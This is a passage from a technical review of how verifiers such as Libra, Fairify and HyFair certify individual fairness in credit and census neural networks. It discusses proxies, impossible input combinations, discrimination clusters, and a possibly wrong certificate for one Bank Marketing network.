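A network that never receives an applicant's race is individually fair by race, and proving this doesn't require a verifier. Removing the attribute is called "fairness through unawareness". Urban and colleagues reject this approach, partly because a network can use a postcode as a stand-in for race, or a first name for gender. Suppose a lender serves two districts, and its network approves everyone in the first and nobody in the second. If 90% of one racial group and 20% of another live in the first district, the network would approve 90% of one group and 20% of the other and still receive a perfect certificate.

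One reply is to treat the proxy as protected. Libra accepts any input as the protected one, and Urban and colleagues point out that the second input in their credit example could be a postcode instead of an age. Libra would then find bias by postcode for large loans. But someone has to identify the proxy first, and the result doesn't show whether the difference between postcodes has anything to do with race. Several attributes that each reveal little about race can also predict it when combined. Protecting all of them would prevent the network from using any of them, even for reasons unrelated to race.

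ε-fairness catches a proxy only if the two people's values for it are within the tolerance. Biswas and Rajan stretch the tolerance to the full range in one query, which asks whether an Adult Census network is fair by race when marital status may differ in any way. Smaller tolerances make sense for age or income but not for postcodes, whose numbers don't measure similarity, and certainly not for names. There is a more basic obstacle too. The definition compares people whose protected attributes differ, so if race is not an input, the verifier can't tell which pairs to compare. The similarity metric that Benussi and colleagues learn from data avoids this, but it requires data that record the protected attribute and can miss a proxy that their model fails to detect.

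Urban and colleagues also suggest choosing the protected inputs with a causal model, which describes how some attributes influence others. If gender affects years of experience through career breaks in this model, experience could also be treated as protected. The certificate's value as evidence of fairness then depends on how accurate the causal model is, and data alone are rarely enough to determine which causal model is right.

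None of these replies helps when the network predicts the wrong thing. Urban and colleagues cite a commercial algorithm, widely used in US health care, that rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick patients because it used the cost of care as a measure of medical need. Comparing matching patients of different races might not reveal the problem, since the fault is in the choice of what to predict. Individual fairness also doesn't require decisions to be correct. If women are scarce in the training data, a credit network may be less accurate for them and still give every woman the same decision as the matching man.

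Conversely, a violation may be something the lender intends. Urban and colleagues imagine a credit policy that ignores age up to some threshold, but above that age becomes stricter as the requested amount rises. Libra would report this as age bias. Such a lender could request a certificate only for ages below the threshold.

A certificate also commits its owner to one definition of fairness, and Vidal and Ferry note that some definitions are incompatible. They see an opportunity in the Rashomon effect, in which many models often reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features. A lender may therefore be able to find a network that depends less on postcode and predicts repayment about as well.

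### Inputs that describe nobody

The Adult Census dataset has a relationship attribute whose values include "husband" and "wife". An individual fairness check by sex changes only the sex entry, so it compares male husbands with female husbands. It never compares husbands with wives, because they also differ in relationship, which is an unprotected attribute. A network could therefore approve every husband, reject every wife and still receive a certificate. Another network could fail the check only because of how it treats female husbands, a combination that should not occur in the data.

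Boxes contain many such combinations because they let each attribute vary independently. They can also be too small. Biswas and Rajan take each attribute's range from the training data, such as 1 to 100 working hours a week, so Fairify's certificates do not cover a later applicant outside those ranges.

These tools weight all combinations of input values equally, which distorts the shares they report. White defendants make up one sixth of Libra's Compas domain regardless of how many defendants are white, presumably because race has six categories. In Adult Census, one of Libra's queries covers white blue-collar workers who are single, and they make up 0.009% of the domain. That would be about three of the 32,561 people in the dataset, though such workers are not rare.

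For the hiring network, 80% of the pairs are fair when every pair counts equally. In the invented population from the previous section, between 86% and 96% of women belong to fair pairs, but the figure could fall below 80% in a population with more low-scoring applicants. The fair share in real data can be higher or lower than the share over the whole domain, as Ma and colleagues' results for Compas and German Credit showed.

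Verifiers can exclude impossible people by adding constraints on the inputs. Akash and colleagues use simple rules, such as one that a married woman cannot be a husband. Solver-based tools can add such a rule directly to the query. Tools that compute bounds over boxes have more difficulty, because they can discard a box only if everyone in it is impossible. If a box contains both possible and impossible people, the bounds cover them all, and including the impossible people may make the bounds too loose.

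Constraints can also make a certificate trivial. If the rule forbids female husbands, a male husband has no counterpart, so the network counts as fair to him whatever it outputs. A meaningful check would have to change "husband" to "wife" along with the sex entry, which changes the definition of fairness. Akash and colleagues suggest using generative models to produce more realistic counterparts, but then the result depends on what those models have learned.

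Targeted queries reduce the problem by narrowing the domain to people the developer cares about. For instance, one of Biswas and Rajan's queries covers only people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. The narrower box can still contain impossible combinations of attribute values.

Libra and the group fairness tools accept population weights, which correct the reported shares. But the weights don't change the verdict on individual fairness, even if nobody like the violating pair ever applies.

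Unlikely combinations of attributes are still worth keeping in the domain, because people who have them do apply for loans. Weighting inputs by how common they are in the population almost hides how the model treats these people. Excluding impossible inputs is therefore easier to justify than ignoring rare ones.

### Discrimination clusters

Individual fairness treats all violations alike. A network that scores a woman at 49% and a matching man at 51% violates it as much as one that scores them at 5% and 95%. Benussi and colleagues' bound on the largest difference is a graded alternative. Akash and colleagues propose another, which counts the distinct outcomes a person could receive.

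Take one set of unprotected attributes x and combine it with each of the K possible protected values z₁, …, z_K. The network F gives K scores, which a function C groups into clusters of nearly equal scores. The network is k-discriminant if some x gives

C(F(x, z₁), …, F(x, z_K)) = k, with k at least 2.

The clusters can be bands of equal width, which Akash and colleagues set to five percentage points. Scores of 12%, 13%, 41% and 88% then form three clusters. The number of clusters measures how arbitrary the treatment is, but not how far apart the scores are. Scores of 2% and 98% form only two clusters, while 31%, 36% and 41% form three, even though all three may lead to rejection. Two almost identical scores can also fall in different bands.

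Their tool, HyFair, first tries to prove the network fair. It joins two copies of the network and uses a mixed-integer solver to maximise the difference between their scores. If the maximum is at most 0.05, HyFair certifies the network, using a test that compares scores instead of classes. Otherwise, the solver returns a violating pair, and HyFair searches from there for inputs with more clusters. It uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse input to avoid getting stuck, and gets a new starting point from the solver when progress stops.

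Akash and colleagues ran the search for four hours at a time on 18 networks from Biswas and Rajan's collection. The table gives averages over ten runs for six of these networks.

| Network | Inputs examined that violate fairness | Average clusters per violation | Most clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC2 | 87.7% | 14.0 | 19.0 |
| AC7 | 0.4% | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| AC12 | 70.8% | 15.7 | 20.0 |
| BM1 | 57.3% | 5.2 | 9.0 |
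| BM2 | 6.4% | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| BM6 | 20.5% | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The maximum is 20, because there are 20 bands between 0% and 100%. Six of the 12 Adult Census networks reached it, so each of those six could give the same person almost any score depending only on protected attributes. None of the Bank Marketing networks exceeded nine.

Violations can be severe even when they are rare, as in AC7, where they were almost as severe as in AC2. For AC2, HyFair found an average of 2,245 violations per run, of which only about four reached 19 clusters, so the number of clusters helps a developer decide which violations to look at first. The percentages in the table describe the inputs that the search visited and are not population estimates.

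Age probably explains much of the Adult Census result. Race and sex together have only ten combinations in this dataset, too few for 20 clusters. Income predictions naturally change between the ages of 20 and 50, so a high count does not by itself show that the network treats anyone wrongly.

HyFair also tries to describe where severe violations occur. It samples 5,000 inputs near a severe case, labels the 5% with the most clusters, and trains a decision tree to separate them from the rest. The tree's rules use only unprotected attributes and can serve as guardrails that stop the system from answering for applicants who match them. For AC12, guardrails cut the share of violating inputs from 70.8% to 0.3%, but the worst case fell only from 20 clusters to 19.2. Retraining AC8 on discriminatory examples raised its worst case from 16.9 clusters to 20.

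Refusals also create work, because somebody would have to decide those cases another way. One rule for AC2 covers people who are not married to a civilian, work roughly 40 to 64 hours a week, have no large capital gains and come from one of six countries, including the United States. Many ordinary workers fit that description.

The cluster counts are lower limits, because a search can miss a worse case. Proving that nobody's scores form more than k clusters would require k + 1 copies of the network, which Akash and colleagues consider intractable for large k. HyFair can therefore prove only ordinary fairness, within its tolerance of five points.

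Even that proof can be doubtful. HyFair's solver found no violations in BM4 or BM7, and Akash and colleagues describe both networks as certified. Yet their results also show that Fairify found an average of 8.4 violations in BM7, with scores spread over about five bands. Scores in five different bands must span more than 15 points, three times what the certificate allows, so the certificate is wrong unless the reported figures are mistaken. The solver had a limit of 100 seconds, and Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their certification depends on this limit. Running one of Fairify's pairs through BM7 would show whether the error is in the certificate or the figures.
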